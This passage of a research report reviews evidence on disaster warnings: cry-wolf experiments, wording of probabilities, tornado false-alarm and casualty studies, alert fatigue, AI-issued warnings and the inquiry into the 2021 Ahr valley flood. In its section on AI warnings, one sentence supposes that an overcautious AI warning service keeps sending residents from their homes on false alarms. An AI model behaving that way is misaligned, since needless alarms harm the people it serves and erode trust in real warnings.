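| **20%** | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| **30%** | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| **40%** | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

At each threshold, one group saw only the temperature and the advice, and another also saw the probability of freezing. A control group got the temperature forecast without any advice. The results cover 354 players and exclude 34 who made wild temperature estimates or salted every night.

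| Threshold | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, with probability | Trust, advice only | Trust, with probability | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.29 | 2.38 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| **20%** | 1.11 | 1.20 | 2.42 | 2.83 | $1,050 | $991 |
| **30%** | 1.10 | 1.23 | 2.69 | 2.77 | $1,033 | $994 |
| **40%** | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.57 | 2.94 | $1,042 | $997 |

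A compliance score of 1.00 means that players' choices matched the advice no more often than those of the control group, who never saw it. Players rated their trust from 1 to 6. The cost is the expected cost of their choices, so a lucky gamble does not lower it.

The first two rows show a cry-wolf effect. Players complied less and made worse decisions when 38 of 56 recommendations were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. Insurance Journal quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as saying that the effect was moderate and that this was the first evidence of it they knew of from a controlled weather experiment.

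But the 11 extra recommendations were for nights with a 10–20% chance of freezing, when salting was not worth the money. A player who ignored them may have lost trust in the aid or may have judged those nights correctly. The drop in compliance was larger among players who could see the probabilities (from 1.20 to 1.06) than among those who could not (from 1.11 to 1.05), which fits the second explanation better, though the thesis reports no test of this difference.

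The experiment also tested Roulston and Smith's proposal to increase compliance by raising the threshold. Among players who were not shown probabilities, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Showing players the probability at the 20% threshold improved both compliance and decisions. It seemed to raise trust too, but the difference could be due to chance.

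Trust did not predict behaviour well. It was highest in the group that had the 40% threshold and saw probabilities, but those players' decisions matched the advice no more often than the decisions of people who had never seen it.

Even the better results were modest. Players with advice alone averaged costs of $1,052 a night. Those who also saw probabilities averaged $1,002, roughly what they would have spent by ignoring the forecast and salting every night ($1,000). Always following the 20% advice would have had an expected cost of $920.

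LeClerc found a more worrying result in earlier experiments with a similar game, where salting was worthwhile above a 17% chance of freezing. When the chance was between about 17% and 23%, players who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. Apparently they thought a one-in-five chance was too small to act on. Disaster agencies often have good reason to warn at probabilities that low or lower, so showing people the probability could discourage them from acting in these cases, even though it improves decisions on average.

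### False alarms against misses

An agency that cuts false alarms by raising its warning threshold will miss more disasters. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, compared the effects of the two errors in an online experiment with 2,000 UK residents. Participants went through ten imaginary seasons, starting each with 500 points. Anyone without protection lost all their points in an extreme season. Before each season, participants saw a forecast probability of extreme conditions, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and stated the most they would pay for protection. At the end, the computer picked one season and a random price, and participants bought protection if their offer was at least that price. Under this rule, nobody gains by misstating what protection is worth to them. Participants were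 paid just under £5 on average.

For nine seasons, one group got accurate probabilities, another got forecasts from a system prone to false alarms, and a third got forecasts from a system prone to misses. In the tenth season all three groups got accurate forecasts, and the researchers compared each group's average offers.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Offer after a warning | Offer without a warning |
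|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 330 points | 170 points |
| **Prone to false alarms** | 305 points | 170 points |
| **Prone to misses** | 349 points | 202 points |

The false alarm ratio was about 25% for the accurate system and 58% for the one prone to false alarms, but offers after a warning were only 8% lower with the second system. Its warnings stated a 70% chance of an extreme season on average, when the true figure was about 44%. A participant who had worked this out from the system's record would have cut their offer by more than a third.

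Offers depended much more on the stated probability. Participants who had seen many false alarms still offered more at a forecast of 85% than at 60%, and their offers rose about as steeply as those of participants who had seen accurate forecasts. The group used to misses paid less attention to the probability once a warning came and tended to offer a lot regardless.

False alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as recent ones, whereas the effect of misses faded. Early false alarms from a badly tuned system may therefore continue to harm an agency after it has fixed the problem. LeClerc also found that trust did not recover when a run of inaccurate forecasts came first. However, ten seasons in ten minutes provide little evidence of how long such an effect would last in a real town.

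Both experiments suggest a smaller cry-wolf effect than early laboratory work did. In the 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled them. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that every false alarm made his warning system less credible. Breznitz's volunteers had something real to fear, but unlike participants in the later studies, they were not weighing the cost of protection against a stated risk.

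### Words, numbers and ranges

*Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a 2022 review by Ripberger and colleagues, concludes that ordinary people can understand and use probabilities when forecasters present them well. It favours numbers over words alone, because people differ widely in what they take a word such as "likely" to mean.

The best-known evidence comes from climate reports, in which the UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* that readers in many countries took such phrases to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the official meaning when the number appeared beside the phrase. An agency that defines "likely" on a separate page should not expect the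 public to apply that definition.

A yes-or-no recommendation is easier to follow than a probability but hides how sure the forecaster is. In one laboratory game with costs and losses like those of the road-salting task, firm recommendations worked better when the right choice was to do nothing, while probabilities worked better at getting people to take precautions. Firm advice to act was more prone to the cry-wolf effect because it sounded certain and then proved wrong. Giving people both a recommendation and a probability kept most of the benefit of each. Explaining how the risk had led to the recommendation did not work as a substitute for stating the risk.

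In another laboratory experiment, which used colour-coded weather warnings, extra information generally raised trust in the warnings but did not always lead to more profitable decisions.

Ranges help people see that a forecast is uncertain, but people can misread drawings of them. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) showed people a range of possible values for a single temperature, such as the night's low. Some of those who saw the range as a graphic mistook its two ends for the day's high and low. A resident could make the same mistake with a river forecast of "3.8 to 5.2 metres", reading it as the day's lowest and highest levels instead of the range of possible peaks.

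### How people misread the hurricane cone

The cone on the US National Hurricane Center's maps shows the range of likely positions for the centre of the storm. It covers two-thirds of past track errors, so at a given lead time the centre should fall outside it about one time in three. Winds, surge and rain often extend far beyond it.

Many people misread the hurricane forecast cone. *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) describes how the public focused on the line down the middle of the cone, which pointed towards Tampa, before Hurricane Charley came ashore well to the south. The landfall surprised people there, even though it was inside the cone and the warning area. Other people treat the edge of the cone as the edge of the danger and feel safe just outside it.

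The cone also widens with time, because forecasts for later days are less certain. In *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations*, Ruginski and colleagues (2016) found that people who saw a cone were more likely than people who saw a set of possible tracks to think the hurricane itself was growing.

Drawing the tracks of an ensemble avoids that error, but in later experiments from the same research group, people judged a place to be in more danger if one of the drawn lines happened to cross it, although the lines were only a sample of possible tracks. With a 1,000-member ensemble, an agency could instead map the probability of damaging wind at each place, which is closer to what residents need to know. They would then need to understand that a 10% chance of such winds can be a good reason to leave.

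### One flood message, three ways

Suppose a river agency drafts this message: "Flooding is possible near the river tonight. Residents should be prepared." The forecast gives a 20% chance that water will enter Mill Street, which floods on about 1.5% of days. The agency has decided that people should leave.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| **Instruction** | River flood warning for Mill Street. Leave before 9 p.m. and go to the school on Church Hill. |
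| **Probability** | There is a 20% chance (1 in 5) that the river will flood Mill Street tonight. |
| **Both** | River flood warning for Mill Street. There is a 1 in 5 chance of flooding tonight, about 13 times the usual risk. Leave before 9 p.m. and go to the school on Church Hill. |

All three improve on the draft, because "possible" could mean almost any probability. They also name the hazard. In an experiment with phone alerts in Sacramento, naming the hazard and its signs helped people understand the message.

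The instruction is the quickest to read and tells people what to do. It is probably the best choice when water is already in the next street, although none of these experiments tested decisions made in minutes. Its weakness shows if the street stays dry, because the message didn't indicate that this was the more likely outcome.

Giving only the probability works for a hospital or shop that knows its own costs. It is risky for most households, since players in the road-salting experiment tended to underreact to probabilities of about this size.

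The evidence favours the third version when people have a few hours. It combines advice with a number, which the better-performing groups received in both games. The comparison with the usual risk follows LeClerc's suggestion that people may need a relative figure to see that an unlikely but dangerous event matters. Doctors have used relative risks in this way, which has sometimes made patients too cautious. An agency should therefore use the comparison only where it already wants people to act.

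Describing the likely damage in a warning may change behaviour less than many agencies hope. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment during threatening weather, in which warnings that described the weather's effects changed behaviour no more than warnings that described only the weather. People responded more when the warning came closer to the event, which the paper attributes to fear of an imminent threat. An early warning gives people more time to act, but some may need a second message before they do.

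### Whether people notice better calibration

Members of the public may not notice calibration, which earlier sections treated as essential for an agency that warns at a set probability. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed each of 150 American online workers a neural network's rain forecasts for 20 days. For each day, the workers rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, learned whether it rained, and then rated their trust in the system.

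Different groups saw different versions of the forecasts. Correcting the network's probabilities against past outcomes cut their average error from about 9 percentage points to less than 1. The correction made no significant difference to people's trust, and their choices followed the corrected forecasts barely more closely than the originals. A second experiment, in which 175 people approved or refused loans, gave similar results.

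The workers could hardly have noticed the improvement. When the chance of rain is 50%, the share of rainy days in a 20-day period typically varies by about 11 percentage points through chance alone, which is more than the error the correction removed. A resident who sees one serious flood forecast a year has even less evidence for judging whether forecasts have improved.

Another version of the forecasts allowed for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a leading psychological account of choice under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Nizri and colleagues used a standard formula for the perceived probability,

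w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.71, a value that other researchers had fitted to Americans. By this formula, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 5% feels like 11%. The correction reverses the distortion by displaying a more extreme number, so a true 79% would appear as 90%.

Applying this correction to the calibrated forecasts made people's choices follow the predictions significantly more closely, but their reported trust still did not change. In the rain experiment, the calibrated and corrected forecasts did better than every other version. The result suggests that people can rely on forecasts in ways they do not report when asked about trust.

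The researchers measured how closely people's choices followed the predictions, not whether they cancelled on the right days, so the result does not show that people made better decisions. The workers in the rain experiment also earned a flat dollar whatever they chose.

The correction would also be dangerous in a disaster warning. A true 5% chance of flooding would appear as about 1.6%, so a hospital that moves its patients at 5% would not move them. It is also uncertain whether the public exaggerates small risks. LeClerc cites evidence that people who learn about a rare event from experience, instead of from a description, tend to underestimate it. Shrinking the number would make their error worse. An agency has better reason to publish the true probability with clear advice than to publish a false one meant to offset the public's misjudgment.

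### Warnings labelled as AI

Machine learning forecasts usually reach the public under an agency's name, but several researchers have studied how people might respond to warnings openly issued by an AI system. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI ones, and their trust and intention to protect themselves were highest when the two sources agreed. When the sources conflicted, people tended to follow whichever gave the higher level of warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

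If people follow the more alarming of two sources, as that last result suggests, a warning from one may protect them when the other misses a disaster. But an overcautious AI service could also keep sending them out of their homes for false alarms, even though they trust the government more.

It is less clear how people react when an AI warning turns out to be wrong. *To run or not to run*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes an experiment in which 420 people in a disaster-prone community see a hurricane alert from either a person or an AI system, with or without a wrong shelter address. The researchers expected people to find the AI less credible and judge its mistakes more harshly, but the abstract gives no results.

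Experiments on behaviour give reason to doubt that expectation. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* describes a virtual reality study led by the University of California, Merced. Nearly three in five participants followed an AI robot into deadly danger after watching it lose its way and admit its mistakes. That is a smaller share than in the staged fire described earlier, where everyone followed the robot.

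Labels that identify a message's author as an AI or a human may also matter less than either side expects. In an experiment with messages about public policy, 92% of the people given such a label believed it, but it had no significant effect on how far the message persuaded them. This is only weak evidence about evacuation orders, because the experiment tested policy arguments.

In *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, Bittle (2026) reports that during Hurricane Isaias a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike. The graphic was wrong. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, heard about it from a meteorologist. She said the manager had wanted local people to focus on the risk to the county. Most emergency agencies do not let staff use generative AI, but Myers and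 most other experts believe its use is already widespread.

The public would have judged that graphic as a message from the county. Experiments that compare "AI" with "government" don't cover this case, which is probably more common. People who trust an official source will also trust whatever tool produced its message, and an error will damage the agency's credibility rather than the chatbot's.

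### How far the results carry over

The stakes in these experiments were a few dollars or pounds, and protection took one click. A real evacuation can cost a week's wages and a hotel bill, and can mean a night in traffic, so an unnecessary one might put people off later warnings far more than a wasted $1,000 of virtual salt. But real danger frightens people more than a game does, and that fear may outweigh their memories of false alarms. We cannot tell from the games which effect is stronger.

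A bigger difference is how often people receive warnings. The road-salting players received up to 56 recommendations in one session and learned the outcome of each immediately. The flood agency in the earlier example issued 30 warnings in 1,000 days, so it would take about five years to issue 56, and most coastal families will never receive that many evacuation orders. The cry-wolf results therefore apply better to frequent warnings, such as those for ice or thunderstorms, than to warnings for a once-in-a-decade hurricane. Even for frequent warnings, the results cover only the false alarm ratios in the road-salting groups, which were between 53% and 68%.

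The volunteers were also unusual. The students averaged 19 years old, and the online workers had signed up for paid work that required reading instructions carefully. Nobody had to persuade a grandparent to leave, ask the neighbours what they were doing or find a lift, as people might in a real evacuation. The researchers also removed anyone who salted every night, the players most like people who heed every warning.

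These limits affect the measured size of the cry-wolf effect more than the comparisons between messages. The size depends on how much people lose from a false alarm and how often one occurs, so an agency can learn little about its own town from the 8% fall in offers. The comparisons are more reliable because the stakes and volunteers were the same for every group. Adding a number to advice helped in more than one game, which is consistent with the wider research that Ripberger and colleagues reviewed. Only a trial with real warnings could establish whether a number would also get more people to leave Mill Street.

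## Casualty records and surveys: false alarms and alarm fatigue

US tornado records come closer than games can to showing whether false alarms lead to deaths, because tornadoes are frequent, the National Weather Service logs every warning, and about three in four warnings are false alarms. People under a tornado warning are supposed to take shelter at once, usually in their own homes. Researchers have compared the warning records with casualty counts and with what people say they did.

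### Casualties where false alarms are common

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect, which they call the false-alarm effect, in data on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They used a regression to estimate the influence of false alarms on casualties while holding other factors constant, including the tornado's strength, the local frequency of tornadoes and the length of the advance warning.

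Simmons and Sutter found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, depending on the areas and periods over which the ratio was measured. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio over the study period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

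Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found a similar link in tornadoes from 1998 to 2017. Their regression has the form

ln(expected casualties) = 0.296 ln P + 6.29 ln S + 1.48 M + 0.579 F − 0.815 W + constant

where P is the number of people in the tornado's path, S is a measure of its energy, M is the share of those people living in mobile homes, F is the local false alarm ratio (from 0 to 1), and W is 1 if there was a warning and 0 if not. A ratio 10 percentage points higher goes with about 6% more casualties (e^0.0579 = 1.06). A warning goes with about 55% fewer.

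Neither study observed whether anyone took shelter, so something else about these areas could explain the extra casualties. Radar is one possible explanation, since Cho and Kurdzo found that the false alarm ratio rises from about 67% to 76% as the radar's view of storms becomes coarser. Forecasters with a poor view may also write less precise warnings, which would put people at risk even if they trusted every warning. The way the weather service counts false alarms could also play a part. It counts a warning as false if nobody confirms a tornado, and weak tornadoes are easier to miss in thinly populated countryside, where an injured person may also be further from a hospital. Time of day could matter too, because it affects the false alarm ratio and earlier research linked it to casualties, but Cho and Kurdzo left it out.

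Even if false alarms cause all the extra casualties, that would not justify withholding many warnings. In Cho and Kurdzo's data, forecasters warned of about 70% of tornadoes, and in recent years about 72% of warnings were false. At those rates, forecasters would issue about 2,500 warnings for every 1,000 tornadoes, and 700 would be hits. By their equation, cutting the false alarm ratio to 62% would reduce casualties only if the detection rate stayed above about 63%. The agency could then withdraw about 830 warnings but lose no more than 65 hits, so the withdrawn warnings must have had, on average, less than about an 8% chance of a tornado. Given the margin of error in the false-alarm estimate, this threshold could be anywhere from 4% to 11%.

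This calculation treats all tornadoes alike. Forecasters already warn of at least 95% of the strongest ones, so most of the additional misses would be weak tornadoes, and the true figure may be somewhat higher. Simmons and Sutter similarly concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms, or more false alarms in return for fewer misses. The service has since moved towards fewer false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters raised their warning threshold and, as a result, miss more storms and give shorter notice. It also reports that Simmons sees merit in reducing false alarms.

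### Two surveys with different answers

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly whether they took shelter. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) and *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) report the two largest relevant surveys. Both compared people's answers with the official false alarm ratio for their county.

| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
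|---|---|---|
| **People** | 804, by landline phone | 4,162, in four online surveys |
| **Place and time** | 17 US places, within about a month of a tornado or warning, 2008–2010 | 12 southeastern states, summer 2016 |
| **Official false alarm ratio** | Above 50% in most places | 87–88% on average |
| **How common people thought false alarms were** | 65% chose 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 | 39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
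| **Action where the official ratio was higher** | Less | No clear difference |
| **Action by people who thought false alarms were more common** | No clear difference | More |

In Trainor and colleagues' regression, a county false alarm ratio 10 points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. If half the people in one county acted, about 45% would act in a county with the higher ratio. The odds of sheltering, compared with doing nothing, were 39% lower. They call this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the official false alarm ratio and protective behaviour, but urge significant caution.

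That caution is justified. Each county has only one false alarm ratio, so the result depends on differences between 17 places, regardless of their populations. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, compared with 13% of the local population. The published fit statistics imply that fewer than half of the 804 interviews entered the main regression, probably because the others had missing answers.

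Lim and colleagues found no such link, and their sample was large enough to make this result informative. Their estimates are consistent with a fall of at most 3% to 6% in the odds of acting for each 10-point rise in the false-alarm ratio, well below Trainor and colleagues' 18%. The true margin is wider because here too people in the same county share a ratio. The Southeast is also a poor place to look for the effect because most participants lived in counties with very high ratios. For about 30% of them, every tornado warning in their county in five years had been a false alarm, and most of the rest had ratios nearly as high. The survey therefore could not detect whether people become less likely to act as the ratio rises from 50% to 80%.

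The last row of the table is harder to explain. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report having acted, but so were people who thought alerts were accurate. One possible reason is that people remember a false alarm better if they acted on it, for example by spending half an hour in a cupboard, than if they ignored it. The false alarm would then not be the cause of the action.

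Lim and colleagues also asked people how they thought they would respond after a false alarm. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of them. People reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. These answers are reassuring about the public's mood, but they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a warning in the middle of the night. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it, which the calculation above supports unless the chance of a tornado is very small.

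### Why people undercount false alarms

In both surveys, people thought false alarms were much less common than official records show, and their estimates had little or no relation to the official false alarm ratio in their county. Part of the gap may come from the questions. Lim and colleagues asked people to rate how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 0 to 100, so an answer of 39 may not mean that 39% of warnings were false.

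Most people also have few warnings to count. The counties in that survey averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, or two or three a year. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells residents afterwards that a warning was false, and the weather service does not publicise the annual false alarm ratio. A resident who heard sirens and then sat through hail and a power cut may reasonably think the warning was right.

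People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of these thought forecasters had lied to them. About 7% described a siren test or a fault, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm for tornadoes. People who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer.

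Oddly, the official ratio predicted behaviour in this survey, but people's own estimates did not. People may learn from experience without being able to estimate how often false alarms occur. Alternatively, counties with high ratios may differ in some other way that discourages sheltering. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### A tornado 10 kilometres away

Suppose a tornado warning covers a square about 31 kilometres across, close to the recent US average area, and a tornado passes through the square 10 kilometres from a village that is also inside it. The weather service records the warning as a hit, but a villager who sheltered and heard only rain may remember it as a false alarm.

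If the boundary of the warning instead runs between the village and the tornado's path, the villager's experience is the same, but the weather service records a false alarm for the warning and a miss for the tornado. Both cases are near misses, or close calls, in which a dangerous event happens but narrowly spares a place. In a plain false alarm, no tornado forms at all.

The usual table of hits, misses and false alarms has no category for near misses. In 2007, Barnes and colleagues proposed a continuum of warning accuracy instead. Trainor and colleagues describe it as separating forecasters' real mistakes from errors due to unavoidable uncertainty, and many of the people they interviewed similarly distinguished justified from unjustified warnings. The term "near miss" has no settled definition, and PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* uses it for an event that came without a warning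 and could have done harm but did not.

Near misses are far more common than direct hits. In Cho and Kurdzo's data, the path of a tornado rated 3 on the official 0-to-5 strength scale covers about 6 square kilometres on average, so more than 99% of a typical warned area escapes even when the warning is correct. If people counted every escape as a false alarm, they would estimate that close to 100% of warnings were false. Their much lower estimates suggest that most people either accept a nearby tornado as a good reason for a warning or forget the warning.

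After a near miss, people may conclude that the danger was real or that their own house is safe. Some evidently decide that they are safe. When Lim and colleagues asked why people had not acted on a tornado alert, 868 said a previous experience had suggested they were not in danger, almost twice the 459 who doubted the alert's accuracy. A short message the next morning showing where the tornado went might persuade more people that the danger was real. PrepareCenter recommends explaining false alarms and near misses in this way, but neither survey tested it.

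### Too many alerts, true or false

People with alarm fatigue pay less attention to alerts, or respond to them less, because they receive so many, whether or not the alerts are true. A Texan who gets 20 accurate alerts about missing children hundreds of kilometres away may switch the alerts off, even though none was a false alarm. Someone whose only tornado warning in five years was false may distrust the next one without being tired of alerts. The two problems need different remedies, because better forecasts reduce false alarms but don't stop accurate alerts from reaching the wrong people.

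Sutton and Wood (2025), in *Opting Out*, studied alert fatigue through interviews with emergency managers and written survey answers from managers and the public. They traced it to the frequency, relevance and content of alerts, and found that it led to desensitisation, complaints and opting out, where people turn alerts off on their phones. Their study defines alert fatigue but does not measure how common it is.

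The main US measurement comes from a survey that RAND, a research organisation, ran immediately after a nationwide test of phone alerts in October 2023. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, sponsored the survey (RAND, *Alerting the Nation*, 2024). The Alerting Authority, a podcast that interviewed the researchers, reported that more than 80,000 people answered and that about 91% of adults with working mobile phones had received the test. That figure is a poor guide to who would get a local flood warning, because people can turn off local alerts but not national ones.

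Intersec, a company in the alerting business, reports in its blog post *The Silent Cell Broadcast Opt-Outs* that an estimated 17.5% of adults had opted out of at least one type of alert. Some may have turned off only alerts about missing children and still receive weather warnings. A later episode of The Alerting Authority, *Do Alerts Really Work?*, adds that opting out was more common among younger and lower-income people.

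CBS News reports that residents of the states that issued the most Amber Alerts, which are about abducted children, were also the most likely to opt out of these and other alerts. Texas, which issued a record 54 in 2024, had the highest opt-out rate, at 29.5%. This pattern fits alarm fatigue better than the false-alarm effect, since an Amber Alert can be accurate and still irrelevant to most people who get it. But a comparison between states cannot rule out other differences, such as how much residents trust the authorities. Fatigue can also affect people who leave alerts on. One woman told CBS News that some people might have acted differently one night if they had known that the sound meant dangerous weather and not, perhaps, another Amber Alert.

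The number of alerts seems to be growing, at least in some places. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns' phones are buzzing with more alerts than ever* (2026) found that agencies in Utah had sent nearly twice as many as the year before. The communications regulator, the FCC, which wants fewer people to opt out of alerts, reported that authorities nationwide had used the phone alert system 95,900 times by February 2025. Neither figure gives the number of alerts per person, because each alert covers only part of the state or country. Phones do not confirm receipt, so agencies do not know who received or read an alert. Measuring fatigue directly would require following the same people as their alerts increased, and no published study appears to have done this.

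### How far the evidence fits together

The road-salting game, the casualty records and Trainor and colleagues' interviews all suggest that people respond less where false alarms are more common. Lim and colleagues' survey does not, and Trainor and colleagues note that most earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no false-alarm effect.

The casualty records and surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a slight change in behaviour could account for the rise in casualties. Suppose that warnings save lives only by getting people to shelter, and that half of those warned do so. By Cho and Kurdzo's figures, a 6% rise in casualties among those warned would require the share who shelter to fall only from 50% to about 48%. Few surveys could detect such a small change, especially if they rely on memories of storms months or years ago. Lim and colleagues' figures are weak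 evidence against even this small effect, because respondents shared county ratios and came from a narrow range of places.

The studies agree better on two other points. People's statements about false alarms predict their behavior poorly, as their stated trust did in the road-salting game. Within the range of false alarm ratios that agencies already have, the ratio explains only a small part of who responds. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, having a family emergency plan predicted action at least as clearly as the county's false alarm ratio did.

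This evidence does not establish how false alarms affect people's response to evacuation warnings, where a false alarm disrupts people's lives far more than a few minutes in a shelter would. However, hurricane warnings come with days of news coverage that lets people judge the danger for themselves.

### More local warnings

Machine learning forecasts could make warnings more precise, more frequent or both, and the difference matters for fatigue, as an earlier change in US practice shows. In October 2007, the National Weather Service stopped issuing tornado warnings for whole counties and began drawing areas around individual storms. By Cho and Kurdzo's counts, the average warned area shrank from 2,370 to 967 square kilometres, and the number of warnings a year fell by about a third. An average place therefore received about 73% fewer warnings, although the false alarm ratio fell only from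 76% to 72%.

The false alarm ratio was about as strongly linked to casualties after the change as over the whole 20 years. The share of false warnings may therefore matter separately from their number, though the estimate for the later years is less certain.

A new forecast could have the opposite effect if an agency used it to warn of more hazards. Suppose a city gets 10 storm alerts a year, six of them false, and a new flash flood service adds 20 more, 12 of them false. The false alarm ratio stays at 60% and the agency's usual scores don't change, but residents get three times as many alerts, and more people might turn them off. Several agencies and companies may also send alerts to the same phone, so none of them controls the total.

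Nobody appears to have tested whether people respond differently to warnings once an agency starts basing them on machine learning forecasts. An agency could test this by introducing the new warnings district by district in random order, then asking residents which alerts they received, what they did and whether they had turned any off. The study would need to run for several seasons, because a household that gets two or three warnings a year takes time to tire of them.

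## Inquiries after missed, late and false warnings

Inquiries and criminal investigations can sometimes show why a particular warning came too late, because investigators can demand emails, phone logs and recordings of emergency calls. Surveys and casualty records cover thousands of warnings but cannot show this. Inquiries and investigations are also among the few occasions when officials are held accountable, meaning that they must explain their decisions and may face consequences for them.

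### The Ahr valley, July 2021

On the night of 14 July 2021, a flood in Germany's Ahr valley killed 135 people. Forecasters had seen danger in the wider region days earlier. The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) sent national authorities its first bulletin on 10 July and formal notifications on 12 and 13 July, according to Global Issues' *Europe's Catastrophic Flooding Was Forecast Well in Advance* (2021). EFAS staff write the forecasts for experts, and only national and regional agencies can use them to issue public warnings.

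The environment agency of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate relied on its own, more detailed river model. In an answer published by the state parliament, Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, the government said that EFAS forecasts were more uncertain and, on small rivers, were not linked to gauge measurements. It said that adopting them directly would therefore have been neither possible nor useful. This was reasonable, but the agency did not start sending data from the Altenahr gauge, on the Ahr, to EFAS until two weeks after the flood.

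Readers can reconstruct the day from two official accounts. *Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the state agency's forecasts, and the state's justice ministry summarised the criminal investigation (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2024).

| Time | What forecasters or officials knew | What they sent or did |
|---|---|---|
| **Morning** | Forecast peak at Altenahr of 2.5 m | State agency raised its regional warning to red, the second-highest level |
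| **14:34** | | District sent an app warning to avoid cellars and riverbanks |
| **17:17** | | State agency raised its warning to the highest level, which triggered more app messages |
| **17:40** | | District's operations team assembled |
| **19:35** | | District told people to avoid ground-floor flats |
| **19:57** | Forecast peak of 5.3 m | State agency posted the forecast on its website |
| **20:43** | Forecast peak of 6.9 m | State agency posted the forecast on its website |
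| **About 21:00** | Operations team recognised the danger to towns downstream | |
| **About 22:00** | | Operations team declared the highest alarm level |
| **23:09** | | District advised people within 50 m of the river to leave |
| **About 02:00** | River peaked at about 10 m at Altenahr | |

The river at Altenahr normally stands at about 0.75 metres, and its highest measured level since 1946 had been 3.7 metres. The morning forecast was well below that record, but by 19:57 the forecast had risen to 1.6 metres above it.

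Trees, caravans and pieces of buildings blocked the bridges, which held the water back and then released it in surges as they collapsed. Berkler and colleagues estimate that this raised the water level at Altenahr by two to three metres. The forecast of 6.9 metres was therefore close to what the river would have reached without the blockages, and it appeared more than five hours before the peak. But the agency lists its two evening forecasts separately from the messages it sent automatically, so someone in the district may have had to look them up.

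The district's operations team was in a poor position to look. It had no duty roster, so that night it consisted of whoever answered their pagers. Mobile reception in its rooms was bad, and most emergency calls went to a control centre in Koblenz. District head Jürgen Pföhler had overall responsibility but was with the team only from about 7 to 8 p.m. Staff had to contact him and others by phone or email about warnings, and more than an hour passed between the highest alarm and the advice to leave.

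Prosecutors found that Pföhler had breached his duty by failing to set up an adequate command structure and by staying away. They also found the warnings unclear and partly too late, but did not blame the team for this, as it had not known the true scale of the flood. In April 2024 they closed the case against Pföhler and the team's leader without charges.

They did so because they could not prove that anyone had died because of these failings. They would have had to show that particular victims would almost certainly have survived if the two men had acted properly, not just that the risk would have been lower. Many of those who died had refused to leave when firefighters warned them or had gone back to save their belongings, and others were asleep.

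A missed warning will rarely meet this standard, because warnings improve people's chances without guaranteeing that any one person survives. In Cho and Kurdzo's tornado data, warnings were associated with about 55% fewer casualties. Even if the warnings caused all of that reduction, a warning would have had only a slightly better than even chance of saving a given victim.

The prosecutors judged the decision not to evacuate the valley that morning by the morning's forecasts, which did not justify an evacuation, and so avoided the common mistake of judging it by what happened later. Their expert also warned against relying on simulations of how the night might have gone, partly because doing so risked judging with hindsight.

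The state parliament held its own inquiry. According to Aussiedlerbote's *Thousands of pages on disaster*, members from the governing parties blamed Pföhler for poor preparation and late warnings but called the flood unforeseeable. Both conclusions suited the governing parties, because Pföhler belonged to the main opposition party and the state government was responsible for the agency that forecast the flood.

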